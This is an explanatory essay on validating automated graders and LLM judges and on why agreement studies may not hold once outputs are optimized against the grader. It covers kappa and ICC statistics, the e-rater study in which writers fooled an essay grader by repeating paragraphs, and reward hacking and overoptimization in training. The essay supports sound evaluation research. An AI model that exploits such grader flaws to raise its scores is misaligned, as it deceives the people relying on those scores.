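# Whether a One-Time Agreement Study Justifies Reusing an Automated Grader on Outputs Optimized Against It

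## Automated graders and the studies that validate them

An automated grader is any automatic procedure that scores outputs in place of a human rater. The outputs can be school essays, search results, computer programs or a chatbot's answers, and the grader can be anything from a short script to a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Developers usually justify a grader with an agreement study, in which they compare its scores with human ratings on one sample of outputs and summarize the match in a coefficient. They then tend to keep using the grader to score new systems, pick the best of several answers, decide which version of a model to keep, and supply the reward when they train a model. The last three uses push outputs towards whatever the grader scores highly, and developers usually run the agreement study before any of this happens.

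### From essay engines to LLM judges

Exam boards had automated markers long before chatbots existed. *Principles of AI use in marking* (Williamson, 2026), a working paper for England's exam regulator Ofqual, sorts these systems into four types. The classical engine computes features that its designers chose, such as vocabulary range, and weights them to fit human marks. A deep neural network trained on human-marked answers finds its own features. The third type is an LLM given extra training on human-marked answers, and the fourth is an LLM that marks from written instructions alone. An expert can fully trace how a mark came about only with the classical engine. The two LLM types may give the same answer different marks on different runs.

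AI developers mostly call automated graders reward models or LLM judges. A reward model is a network that they train on human comparisons of answers to give each answer a single number, meant to reflect how much people would like it. An LLM judge is a grader made from a prompted language model. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes judges that score one answer at a time, compare two or rank a list, with or without a reference answer. Many judges work from a rubric, a written list of weighted criteria that the judge marks as met or unmet. A grader doesn't have to contain a language model. A script that checks whether a program's numerical output is within a tolerance of a reference is also a grader if an expert would otherwise check the result.

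Developers replace human raters mainly to save time and money. *D3-Gym* (Moussa, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 565 scientific programming tasks, each with a script that checks solutions. PhD students needed 175 hours to write and validate such scripts for 50 tasks, or three and a half hours per task. A language model planned and wrote the scripts for the whole collection for $153, about 27 cents each. At that price, developers can grade outputs that would have been too expensive to have people grade. Microsoft already uses OpenAI's models to judge the relevance of Bing search results, according to *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025).

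How much accuracy is lost by replacing human graders with automated ones depends heavily on the task. The assessment company No More Marking asks judges which of two pieces of children's writing is better. *The black box of AI assessment*, by Christodoulou and Wheadon, reports that two humans give the same answer about 85 percent of the time, and that the company's AI judges match a human 82 to 83 percent of the time. AI markers do much worse on university essays. The University of Cambridge's *AI in university assessment* found that they put 35 to 63 percent of essays in the same degree band as human markers did, depending on the university. A developer who wants to use a grader therefore has to check it on the task at hand, which is the purpose of an agreement study.

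### How an agreement study works

To validate an automated grader, a researcher draws a sample of outputs, often between fifty and a few hundred. One or more people rate them, ideally without seeing the grader's scores, and the grader scores the same outputs. The researcher then measures agreement with a simple percentage, with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, or, for numerical scores, with some form of correlation. If the figure is high, or about as high as the figure for two humans, the researcher declares the grader valid and does no further validation.

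*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports a careful agreement study. Five domain experts relabelled a sample of the decisions made by three LLM judges, without knowing the judges' decisions or which model had produced the output. The judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, and the paper concludes that this supports using the judges to score its benchmark at scale. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) describe such a check as the typical last step in work with LLM judges, and object that it captures only one aspect of validity, which is whether the scores agree with a chosen reference.

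### Two validations from 2026

Two recent studies report nearly the same coefficient for graders that went on to quite different work.

The first comes from the construction of D3-Gym. Moussa and colleagues started with programs that an earlier system had adapted from scientists' public code. They ran each program and used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as an LLM judge to decide whether it had produced complete and meaningful results, or just an empty file or an error message. To check the judge, one author independently labelled 52 of the outputs. Judge and author agreed on 48, for a kappa of 0.85, and in all four disagreements the judge rejected an output that the author accepted.

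That pattern is reassuring for a filter, although the sample is small. The precision and recall that Moussa and colleagues report imply that the author rejected 21 of the 52 outputs, and the judge could have wrongly passed only those 21. A judge that wrongly passes 13 percent of bad outputs would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of rejecting all 21.

The judge then graded the outputs of 1,263 tasks and passed 565. The study fits this use very closely because its sample came from the same construction process as the rest of the outputs, and the researchers discarded the failures instead of revising the programs until they passed.

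*Edit Recommendation* (Kikuta, 2026) tests whether a language model can guess what change a user will request next, after a chatbot has drafted some code or a document. The grader, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, broke the user's actual request into a list of required changes and counted a guess as a match only if it satisfied every one. It graded each guess three times, and the majority verdict stood. To validate the grader, Kikuta drew 100 guesses evenly from the eight language models under comparison, 50 that the grader had counted as matches and 50 that it had not. One annotator, who could not see the verdicts, agreed with 93 of them, for a kappa of 0.86. The annotator disagreed with four of the matches and three of the non-matches.

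Kikuta used this judge for several things. One was scoring the eight models. The sample represents this use best, because it consisted of those models' guesses and none of the models had trained on the judge's verdicts. Kikuta also used the judge's verdicts on 40,711 examples to train another model as a gate, which decides whether a set of guesses is good enough to show to the user, and then used the judge to measure how well the gate worked. The gate selects suggestions that the judge would probably approve, but the 100 guesses in the study had gone through no such selection. Kikuta also built a baseline of five stock requests, chosen from 45 candidates for the number of matches the judge gave them, and the sample contained none of these requests.

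D3-Gym also uses checking scripts as graders, and their validation study differs more from how they are used. Moussa and colleagues collected 424 solutions to 50 held-out tasks from two strong models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and scored each solution with both the automatic script and a human-written one. The verdicts agreed in 87.5 percent of cases, which is close to the figures above. But a cruder method whose scripts passed none of the correct solutions still reached 86.1 percent, because most of the solutions were wrong. The published rates imply that the automatic scripts passed 72 solutions, 33 of which the human-written scripts failed. Moussa and colleagues attribute the disagreements to solutions that barely meet the human thresholds, which would explain wrongful failures better than wrongful passes.

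They then used such scripts to filter attempts by several smaller Qwen3 models, and trained the models on the attempts that passed. In two case studies they also gave a coding agent 40 rounds to improve its score under a script. The agreement study had included neither the Qwen3 attempts nor any solution revised over many rounds.

### Four uses, in order of pressure

It helps to order the later uses of a grader by how hard each one searches for a high score.

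An automated grader faces the least optimization pressure when it scores a system that nobody trained, tuned or selected using its scores. Ideally, benchmarks work this way. Dietz and colleagues looked at 60 search systems, few of which contained an LLM grader, and found that an LLM grader called Umbrela ranked them much as human assessors did.

Choosing among outputs by their grades optimizes them against the grader to some degree. In the standard method, best-of-n, a system generates n answers to one prompt and the developer keeps the one the grader scores highest. When n is 100, the chosen answer may have outscored the other 99 because it is good or because the grader errs in its favour.

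A developer can also choose among whole systems, such as two prompts or snapshots of a model from different points in its training. Merged models can be chosen the same way. Merging combines the internal weights of several models into a single model, often as a weighted average, and a developer can try many mixing proportions and keep the mixture with the best average score. Averaging over many outputs removes much of the luck from such comparisons, but it does not remove a systematic bias in the grader, such as one toward longer answers.

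Training usually puts the most optimization pressure on the grader. The model being trained, called the policy, produces answers, the grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. This can repeat for thousands of rounds. Filtering a model's own attempts and training on those that pass, as in D3-Gym, is a milder form of this process. The order of the four uses is rough, since keeping the best of ten thousand answers may well apply more pressure than a few steps of training.

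Published work sometimes goes almost directly from an agreement study to training against the grader. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (2026) had three legal experts rate the policy's outputs on 200 cases, then used the judge whose scores correlated best with theirs to supply rewards. That sample at least came from the model being trained. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) instead checked its judges on 50 samples from a published collection of everyday conversations. On two of the four qualities, even the strongest judge's scores had correlations of only 0.34 and 0.35 with those of human annotators. The grading in training was then done by a smaller and cheaper judge, chosen because it agreed with the strongest one.

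Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a reliable sign of success once it becomes a target. A grader's scores may therefore become a poor measure of quality once someone optimizes outputs to raise them, even if they tracked quality well before.

### Validity belongs to a use

Educational testing has worked on this problem for decades, since pupils have always prepared for their tests. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, an influential 1995 article, Messick wrote that validity "is not a property of the test or assessment as such" and located it in the meaning of the scores and the actions that people base on them. He saw validation as a continuing process, because researchers have to keep gathering evidence on whether that meaning carries over to other groups and settings. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses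 of Test Scores*, turned the idea into a method in which evaluators write down every inference that leads from a score to a decision, along with its assumptions, and look for evidence on each. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) points out that this method separates support for an interpretation of a score from support for a consequential use of it.

The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing, which three American professional bodies publish jointly, also define validity relative to the proposed uses of a score. Evidence that a mathematics test places pupils in the right course does not show that the test can evaluate their teachers, so anyone who wants to use it that way needs new evidence.

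Some theorists object to this definition, arguing that what a score means and what to do with it are separate questions that a single word should not cover. This disagreement matters little for automated graders, because optimization threatens both the meaning of a score and its use. After a model has trained against a grader, a score of 9 out of 10 may no longer indicate the quality it did before.

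Ofqual's working paper applies this tradition to machine marking, and two of its points bear on agreement studies. One is Williamson's observation that, when agreement is the only evidence, a developer can claim only that a grader predicts human markers' marks, not that it improves on those markers or does exactly what they do. A grader can predict human marks by means that have little to do with quality. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that a program given only the surface form of the answers could reproduce 55 to 67 percent of the labels in five public collections.

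The conditions of the study should also match those of the planned use. Students who know a machine will mark their work are likely to shift their effort towards what the machine can detect, so a study of students who did not know may give a wrong estimate of how good the marks will be. Best-of-n, merging and training have a similar effect on a model's outputs, without anyone intending it.

A grader need not fail once people have a reason to seek high marks from it. Christodoulou has tried to get an undeserved top mark from No More Marking's AI judges and so far has found no way to do it. But the company does not rely on a single study, since humans still make 10 percent of the judgements, enough for a person to see every piece of writing twice.

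An agreement study bears fairly directly on one of the four uses, scoring systems that were not optimized against the grader, as long as their outputs resemble those in the sample. In the other three uses, the outputs come from a search for high scores, and samples like those in the D3-Gym and edit-recommendation studies contain no such outputs. How far the evidence extends depends first on what a kappa of 0.85 establishes about the sampled outputs.

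## What kappa, intraclass correlation and correlation establish

The simplest way to measure agreement is to count how often the grader and a human give the same verdict. In the D3-Gym check, the two agreed on 48 of 52 outputs, or 92 percent. That percentage is hard to interpret on its own, because two people who passed and failed outputs at random would also agree fairly often.

### Pass-or-fail verdicts

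Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters got from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

kappa = (A − E) / (1 − E)

A is the observed agreement. E is the agreement expected if both raters kept their acceptance rates but chose at random which outputs to accept. The D3-Gym author accepted 31 of the 52 outputs and the judge accepted 27. At those rates, they would both accept an output 31 percent of the time by chance and both reject one 19 percent of the time, which makes E 0.504. A was 0.923, so kappa is 0.85. A kappa of 0 would mean that they agreed only as often as expected by chance, and a negative kappa would mean that they agreed less often than that.

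Kappa doesn't show whether the grader is too strict or too lenient. The D3-Gym judge and the author disagreed on four outputs, which the judge rejected and the author accepted. If those verdicts had been reversed, kappa would have been the same, but four failed programs would have got through the filter. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, therefore ask researchers to publish the full two-by-two table of verdicts or, failing that, precision (the share of the grader's passes that the human also passed) and recall (the share of the human's passes that the grader also passed).

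On pass-or-fail labels, five common coefficients are always equal, as Rao and Callison-Burch point out: Pearson's correlation, Spearman's and Kendall's rank correlations, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient. Researchers often report several coefficients side by side, but these five amount to one piece of evidence. Ranking data that take only two values just relabels them, so Spearman's correlation, which is computed on ranks, equals Pearson's. Kendall's method, which compares outputs in pairs, reduces to the same formula once it allows for ties.

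Kappa is closely related to these five but not identical. If the human passes a share p of the outputs, the grader passes a share q, and both pass a share b, then:

phi = (b − pq) / √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q))

kappa = 2(b − pq) / (p(1 − q) + q(1 − p))

The two are equal when p equals q, and otherwise kappa is closer to zero. A gap between them therefore means the grader is stricter or more lenient than the human. In the D3-Gym check, the gap was only 0.01.

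When a judge may answer "cannot assess", a researcher can drop those cases, count them as fails or keep them as a third category, and each choice measures a different kind of agreement. Dropping them measures agreement only on cases where both raters gave a verdict, which may well be the easy ones. Rao and Callison-Burch found that the 24 papers they surveyed rarely stated which option they had used. Similarly, when a rubric has several criteria, a kappa computed on the pooled verdicts can differ a lot from the average of the kappas for each criterion.

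### Scores on a scale

For numerical scores, a near miss should count as less of a disagreement than a wild one. Weighted kappa takes this into account. With the usual quadratic weights:

weighted kappa = 1 − D / R

D is the average squared difference between the grader's score and the human's score for the same output. R is the same average after pairing the grader's scores with the human's at random. Squaring makes a two-point difference count four times as much as a one-point difference.

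Pearson's correlation measures something weaker, which is how closely the two sets of scores follow a rising straight line:

r = C / (Sg × Sh)

Pearson's r is the covariance of the grader's and the human's scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. Squaring r gives the share of the variance in the human scores that a straight-line prediction from the grader's scores would explain. For a correlation of 0.35, like the dialogue judge's on one quality, that share is about 12 percent. Spearman's version applies the same formula to ranks. If there are no ties, Kendall's version is the share of pairs of outputs that both raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

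The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the outputs. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, treat each score as the sum of an output's true score, a rater's systematic bias and random error. If these vary by amounts T, B and N, the two main forms are:

consistency ICC = T / (T + N)

absolute-agreement ICC = T / (T + B + N)

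Only the absolute-agreement form counts it as a fault if one rater is harsher than another. For one grader and one human, and a reasonably large sample, the formulas become:

consistency ICC = 2C / (Vg + Vh)

absolute-agreement ICC = 2C / (Vg + Vh + d²)

Vg and Vh are the variances of the two sets of scores, and d is the difference between their averages. The absolute-agreement version of the intraclass correlation is practically the same as weighted kappa with quadratic weights.

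These coefficients can differ widely on the same scores. Suppose a human gives five answers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 points out of 10, and the grader gives them 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. Both correlations and the consistency ICC are 1.00, but the absolute-agreement ICC is 0.36 and the two raters never give the same score. If the grader instead gives 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4, both correlations are still 1.00, but both forms of the ICC are 0.80 because the grader's scores span a narrower range than the human's.

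If the grader adds three points to every score, the ranking of systems doesn't change, but a developer who accepts every answer above a fixed score will accept many that the human would have rejected. Liljequist and colleagues recommend computing the different forms of ICC side by side, because a consistency ICC well above the absolute-agreement ICC indicates a systematic bias.

An ICC can also describe either a single rater or the average of several. Averaging k raters divides the random error by k:

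average-rater consistency ICC = T / (T + N/k)

A single-rater ICC of 0.60 becomes 0.82 for the average of three raters, even though the individual raters are no more reliable. If a paper reports an ICC of 0.82 without naming the form, readers therefore can't tell how reliable a single run of the grader would be. Specialists don't always agree on which form to use. *Assessing test–retest reliability of patient-reported outcome measures using intraclass correlation coefficients* (Qin, Nelson and colleagues, 2018) found no consensus for the case where patients fill in the same questionnaire twice.

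When a study pools answers to many prompts, the correlation can also be high because the grader tells easy prompts from hard ones, even if it ranks the answers to any one prompt poorly.

### How the mix of outputs changes the coefficient

The table shows how changing the share of good outputs in the sample affects the results for a grader that correctly judges 90 percent of good outputs and 90 percent of bad ones.

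| Share of outputs that are good | Raw agreement | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa | Share of the grader's rejections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 50% | 0.80 | 90% |
| 90% | 90% | 76% | 0.59 | 50% |
| 95% | 90% | 82% | 0.43 | 32% |
| 99% | 90% | 88% | 0.14 | 8% |

The grader is the same in every row. Kappa falls because two raters who pass nearly everything would agree most of the time by chance, which leaves less room for the grader to do better than chance.

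Statisticians often call this the kappa paradox, and it appears in real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes two examiners who agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, or 88 percent, but had a kappa of only 0.18 because nearly all their shared verdicts were "yes". Rearranging the data so that "yes" and "no" were about equally common, with the same 53 agreements, raised kappa to 0.77. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* shows that kappa can even be negative if the raters never agree on a "no". Some researchers report an adjusted kappa that removes the effect of prevalence, but for pass-or-fail verdicts it equals 2A − 1, where A is raw agreement, so it adds no information.

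I would be wrong to treat the drop as a mere artefact, however.

The last column of the table shows a real loss for anyone who acts on the grader's rejections, because when 95 percent of outputs are good, two thirds of the rejections are mistakes. Kappa is not a fixed property of the grader, so a developer cannot assume that a value measured on one set of outputs holds for another.

The edit-recommendation study's kappa of 0.86, for example, comes from a sample that Kikuta balanced between matches and non-matches. If the grader had the same error rates on a set where it counted only a tenth of guesses as matches, kappa would be 0.71, and the grader would miss more than a third of the true matches.

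The ICC similarly depends on how much quality varies in the sample. Suppose the random error in the scores has a standard deviation of half a point. If the true scores have a standard deviation of one point, the consistency ICC is 0.80. If they have a standard deviation of only half a point, perhaps because all the answers come from strong models, the ICC is 0.50. Including some terrible answers in the sample can therefore raise an ICC or a correlation, and keeping only high-scoring outputs tends to lower it.

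### Rare failures in production

The effect of prevalence is largest when a grader looks for rare failures. If a share r of outputs is bad, and the grader flags a share d of the bad ones and a share f of the good ones, then:

share of flags that are correct = rd / (rd + (1 − r)f)

MagicSchool, whose AI products are used by millions of teachers, ran into this problem with its LLM judges, each of which looks for one kind of failure, such as factual errors or excessive praise. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 of these judges on 2,482 synthetic cases and checked their flags. Only 24 of the 4,002 flags (0.6 percent) were correct, but the wrong flags made up less than 8 percent of the roughly 52,000 verdicts. If the judges missed no failures, their raw agreement with a perfect rater would have been 92 percent and their kappa about 0.01.

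The company then redesigned the judges. It chose a model for each one, reworded many of the rubrics so that only clear failures counted, and in most cases ran the judge several times and raised a flag only if every run failed the response. The number of flags fell to 88, of which 43 (48.9 percent) were correct. The redesigned judges also caught all 570 deliberately blatant failures. These results are probably somewhat too favorable, because the team tuned the judges on the same 2,482 cases and checked the flags before and after the redesign by different methods. Catching blatant failures is also weak evidence of how many subtle ones the judges miss. But the gain is large, and it shows that a grader that does very badly on rare failures can sometimes be improved.

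Prevalence matters less for choosing between graders. *HALLMARK (2026)* compares tools that look for invented references in papers. If 2 percent of references are invented, only about 16 percent of the flags from the best independent tool are correct. But the tools' ranking by precision is the same at any prevalence, because it depends only on the ratio of d to f.

### An audit of 21 judges

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of these measures. They tested 21 LLM judges from nine providers, collecting about 541,000 judgments on three public collections of paired answers. MT-Bench has experts' preferences between chatbot answers, JudgeBench has pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench has pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer.

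On MT-Bench, the judges matched the human verdict 79 to 85 percent of the time, but their kappas ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. The gap between agreement and kappa was 33 to 41 percentage points for every judge on MT-Bench, and it averaged 24 points on JudgeBench and 10 on RewardBench.

Chance agreement can't fully explain the gap, although Norman and colleagues attribute it to that. They put chance agreement on MT-Bench at about one third, which would turn 85 percent agreement into a kappa of 0.78, not 0.48. Their percentages exclude pairs that the humans called a tie, but the kappas apparently include them, so much of the gap may come from the judges' failure to recognise ties. The practical advice still holds, since a reader who saw only "85 percent agreement" would have missed this weakness.

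The judges' rankings also changed from one collection to another. The largest shift was 14 places according to the paper's summary and 15 according to its detailed results, for Llama 3.3 70B, which came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. Some of this movement is probably noise, because neighbouring judges on MT-Bench were on average less than one point of kappa apart. But Llama's kappa on JudgeBench was 0.28, against 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6, and noise is unlikely to explain that difference. A judge that predicts well which answer people like can evidently still be bad at spotting which one is right.

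Repeatability was a poor guide to validity. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable but useless. Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts every time, with a repeatability of 0.992, but it favoured one position, choosing the answer there about 69 percent of the time even though each pair appeared in both orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed a milder version of the same pattern.

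None of the 21 judges in the audit showed more than a negligible preference for longer answers, a bias that studies of older judges often reported. Norman and colleagues caution that they tried only one rubric.

### Outputs with more than one defensible rating

All these coefficients take the human rating as the standard, which is a problem when a rater could defend more than one answer. Whether a comment is toxic, for example, may depend on its context or on what "toxic" means. A rater forced to choose yes or no will pick one, and the record won't show that the other seemed just as reasonable.

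In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied how agreement studies are affected when raters must pick one answer but find several reasonable. If humans in doubt tend to answer "no" and a judge in doubt tends to answer "yes", the two will seem to disagree even when they consider the same answers reasonable. Their answers can also match when they differ on which answers are reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices alone aren't enough to recover the full set of answers that raters found reasonable, unless the instructions tell raters how to resolve every doubtful case. Collecting more forced choices doesn't help.

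They then compared eight LLM judges on 11 rating tasks. In the toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed best with the humans' forced choices. Mistral Small ranked seventh of eight on that measure but first when judges were compared with all the answers that humans would accept. Claude's decisions about which comments to filter out were 30 percent less consistent with human decisions than Mistral's.

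These figures depend on an assumption about which other answers the human raters would have accepted. Guerdan and colleagues had only forced choices from the humans, so they modelled those other answers using a range of values estimated from the LLMs. The 30 percent is therefore an estimate of how bad the problem can get, not how bad it usually is. Researchers can address the problem with fairly little extra work by adding a "maybe" option with clear instructions, or by asking raters to tick every answer they consider reasonable. In the simulations, doing both kinds of rating on just 100 items recovered most of the benefit.

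### Testing whether a grader can replace a rater

A researcher can't decide from a coefficient alone whether to use the grader. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) offers a statistical test with a yes-or-no result. The test needs at least three human annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out one annotator at a time. For each item, it checks whether the LLM or the omitted annotator comes closer to the remaining annotators, and a tie counts in favour of both. It then calculates the percentage of items that count in favour of each. The LLM beats the omitted annotator if its percentage is significantly higher than the annotator's percentage minus a margin, which represents the money and effort the LLM saves. The LLM passes if it beats at least half the annotators, after a correction for testing several of them.

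At least one LLM passed on nine of the ten datasets with some prompting method, but the result depends heavily on the margin. Calderon and colleagues recommend 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. The LLMs passed on almost every dataset when the margin was above 0.3 and failed on almost every dataset when it was below 0.05. Passing therefore means that the LLM is good enough given its price, which is a weaker claim than saying it is as good as an expert.

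Skewed labels can also make the test misleading. In SummEval, a collection of rated summaries, humans gave the top score for factual consistency 89 percent of the time. Mistral-v3 was the only LLM to pass the test for that quality when the prompts contained no examples. It also gave the top score very often, but its scores across the whole collection had a correlation of just 0.12 with the humans'. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight in such cases.

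A successor, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), does not require the same people to rate every item. It replaces one of the human ratings of each item with the LLM's and measures how much agreement within the panel falls. By default, it allows disagreement to rise by at most a tenth. Across 20 datasets and 18 LLMs, 71 of 201 combinations (35 percent) passed, and the test often needed only about 100 items. When each LLM used the best of five prompting methods, 95 combinations passed. Some of that increase may be luck, because each LLM had five chances to pass.

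### Thresholds and sampling error

Researchers who don't run such a test usually compare their coefficient with a conventional threshold. The best-known labels for kappa come from Landis and Koch, who in 1977 called values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and above 0.80 almost perfect. They acknowledged that these boundaries were arbitrary. The label for the grader in the table above would change from "substantial" to "slight" without any change in the grader's behaviour.

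Scales for labeling ICC values differ. *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* uses one on which 0.80 is good and only values above 0.90 are excellent, while *Treatment and Management of Anaplastic Thyroid Carcinoma* uses one on which anything above 0.74 is excellent.

Essay scoring has more demanding rules, which Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012) proposed in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. According to Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, testing companies commonly apply three of them:

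- The weighted kappa or correlation between machine and human should be at least 0.70, which means that the machine accounts for roughly half the variance in the human scores.
- It should be less than 0.10 below the figure for two humans.
- The average machine score should be within 0.15 standard deviations of the average human score, a check that catches the constant offset that correlation ignores.

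Agreement is also only one of five kinds of evidence in that framework. The other four concern whether the scoring method suits the purpose of the test, how the scores relate to independent measures, whether they generalize across tasks and test forms, and what consequences they have for different groups of test takers.

The comparison with two humans is useful because human error limits how well any grader can match a single rater. A response's "true score" is the average that an unlimited number of such raters would give it. If the raters' errors are independent, the machine's correlation with the true score equals its correlation with one human divided by the square root of the correlation between two humans. On one writing task that Casabianca and colleagues analysed, two humans had a correlation of 0.82, and the machine's estimated correlation with the true score was 0.99. A machine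 can therefore agree with a human more closely than a second human does. The true score still includes any mistake that all the raters share.

Small samples make it less certain whether kappa meets any given threshold. A standard approximation gives a 95 percent confidence interval for kappa of about 0.70 to 0.99 for the D3-Gym check, which had 52 outputs, and 0.76 to 0.96 for the edit-recommendation study, which had 100 guesses. With a balanced sample and 92 percent agreement, a researcher would need about 450 outputs to narrow the interval to 0.05 on either side. The interval is wider when one verdict is rare. If 95 of 100 outputs are good, the grader from the table would have a kappa of 0.43 with an interval of roughly 0.15 to 0.71, because the sample has only five bad outputs for testing whether the grader can recognise them.

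A perfect result on a small sample is also uncertain. One of MagicSchool's judges caught all 12 of its blatant failures, but the confidence interval for its true catch rate extends down to 73.5 percent. Rubrics can make a sample look larger than it is, since ten verdicts on one essay aren't ten independent observations. Rao and Callison-Burch advise estimating the uncertainty by resampling whole outputs instead of individual verdicts.

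### What a good coefficient certifies

A high coefficient shows that the tested version of the grader, with the prompt and settings used in the study, gives scores close to those of the study's raters, who applied a particular rubric to a particular mix of outputs. How close depends on the coefficient, and the confidence interval accounts only for chance variation in sampling from that mix.

The raters, the rubric and the model version all matter in practice. Different raters can change the result, and Calderon and colleagues warn that an LLM may pass their test simply because the human annotators were poor. MagicSchool's judge for shallow answers flagged 55 percent of the test cases before a redesign and 0.1 percent after the redesign gave it a new rubric and a panel of five runs. When a vendor upgraded the model behind the company's factual-accuracy judge, the pass rate fell from 97 to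 11 percent in a single day, although the team found that the responses had not become worse.

The mix of outputs is the hardest part to keep constant. Calderon and colleagues advise testing a grader separately in each domain where someone plans to use it. Omar and colleagues assume that the rated items represent the ones the grader will later score, which may no longer be true once someone selects outputs for high scores or trains a model to produce them.

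## Why agreement on ordinary outputs may not hold on optimized ones

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE admissions test for American graduate schools, tested its essay grader, e-rater, on ordinary essays and then on essays written to fool it. At the time, e-rater could measure 50 to 60 features, such as sentence structure, phrases that signal an argument ("in conclusion") and vocabulary specific to the topic. For each essay question, it used the 8 to 12 features that best predicted human readers' scores.

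Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2000), in *Comparing the Validity of Automated and Human Essay Scoring*, measured agreement on ordinary essays from about 1,700 prospective graduate students. On a six-point scale, the automated grader e-rater gave a score within one point of a human reader's 94 percent of the time.

The same researchers then asked people to write essays that would earn undeserved scores, and reported the results in *Stumping E-Rater* (2001). They also summarized the study in *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test*, edited by Wendler and Bridgeman (2014). The 27 writers included students, linguistics professors and ETS's own assessment specialists. Each received a description of how e-rater worked, including cue words it looked for. For each question, they tried to write one essay that e-rater would overrate and one that it would underrate. Two trained readers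 scored all 63 essays without knowing what the writer of each had intended.

| | Ordinary essays | Essays meant to fool e-rater |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers gave the same score | 68% | 52% |
| Two readers were within one point | 99% | 92% |
| E-rater and a reader gave the same score | 48% | 34% |
| E-rater and a reader were within one point | 94% | 65% |

E-rater overrated 26 of the 30 essays that their writers expected it to overrate. It overrated six by only half a point, which could easily be noise, but 20 by at least one point, including eight by at least two. The writers had more trouble getting it to underrate essays and succeeded with 10 of 24.

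The most successful trick was to repeat the same paragraphs several times, sometimes rewording the first sentence. According to the annotated bibliography in a 2013 position statement by NCTE, the American association of English teachers, some of these essays got a 6 from e-rater and very low scores from human readers. Rambling and faulty logic also worked if the essay had relevant vocabulary and complex sentences.

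The unusual essays were also somewhat harder for people to score, but that explains little of the drop. The two readers' scores still correlated at 0.82, about the same as on ordinary essays, while e-rater's scores correlated with theirs at only 0.42 and 0.37. ETS later added a filter that sends repetitive essays to human readers.

The first study's finding was correct for the essays it covered. Presumably very few of the 1,700 students had handed in the same paragraph three times, so a grader that rewarded repetition could still agree with readers almost as often as one that didn't. But training a language model against the grader reinforces any such pattern that raises the model's score.

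### Rare errors

Suppose that 1 percent of a system's outputs have a flaw that the grader wrongly rewards. A random sample of 100 outputs has a 37 percent chance (0.99^100) of containing no example of the flaw. A researcher would need about 300 outputs for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. A single example among 100 outputs would lower raw agreement by only one percentage point, which would be easy to miss.

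Optimization can make the same flaw common. If flawed answers always get the highest score, best-of-100 will choose one whenever the batch contains one, which happens for 63 percent of prompts. Training can make the flaw even more common, because the policy can learn to produce it every time.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an invented example in which a model has only three possible answers to a prompt. The grader's score is 60 percent true quality and 40 percent an irrelevant feature that answer C has a lot of.

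| Answer | Share of ordinary outputs | True quality | Grader's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

On ordinary outputs, the correlation between score and true quality is 0.88, which would satisfy almost any threshold. A sample of 52 outputs, the size of the D3-Gym check, has a 35 percent chance of containing no C, and the correlation in such a sample would be 1.00.

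When the grader chooses the best of n answers, average true quality first rises, from 0.74 with no selection to 0.84 at n = 4, because the grader picks A over B. As n grows further, C appears in more batches, and the grader picks it whenever it appears. Average true quality falls to slightly below 0.74 at n = 19 and to 0.47 at n = 100, while the grader's average score keeps rising. This is overoptimization, the stage at which the score still rises while true quality stalls or falls. Here it comes entirely from C, which made up 2 percent of the original outputs.

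Real graders can also be good almost everywhere and still produce bad results. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) is a study of hand-written reward functions, which are formulas that score each step an AI agent takes. According to the paper, such a formula can lead to very poor behaviour even though correcting it on a few kinds of step may be enough to restore the best behaviour.

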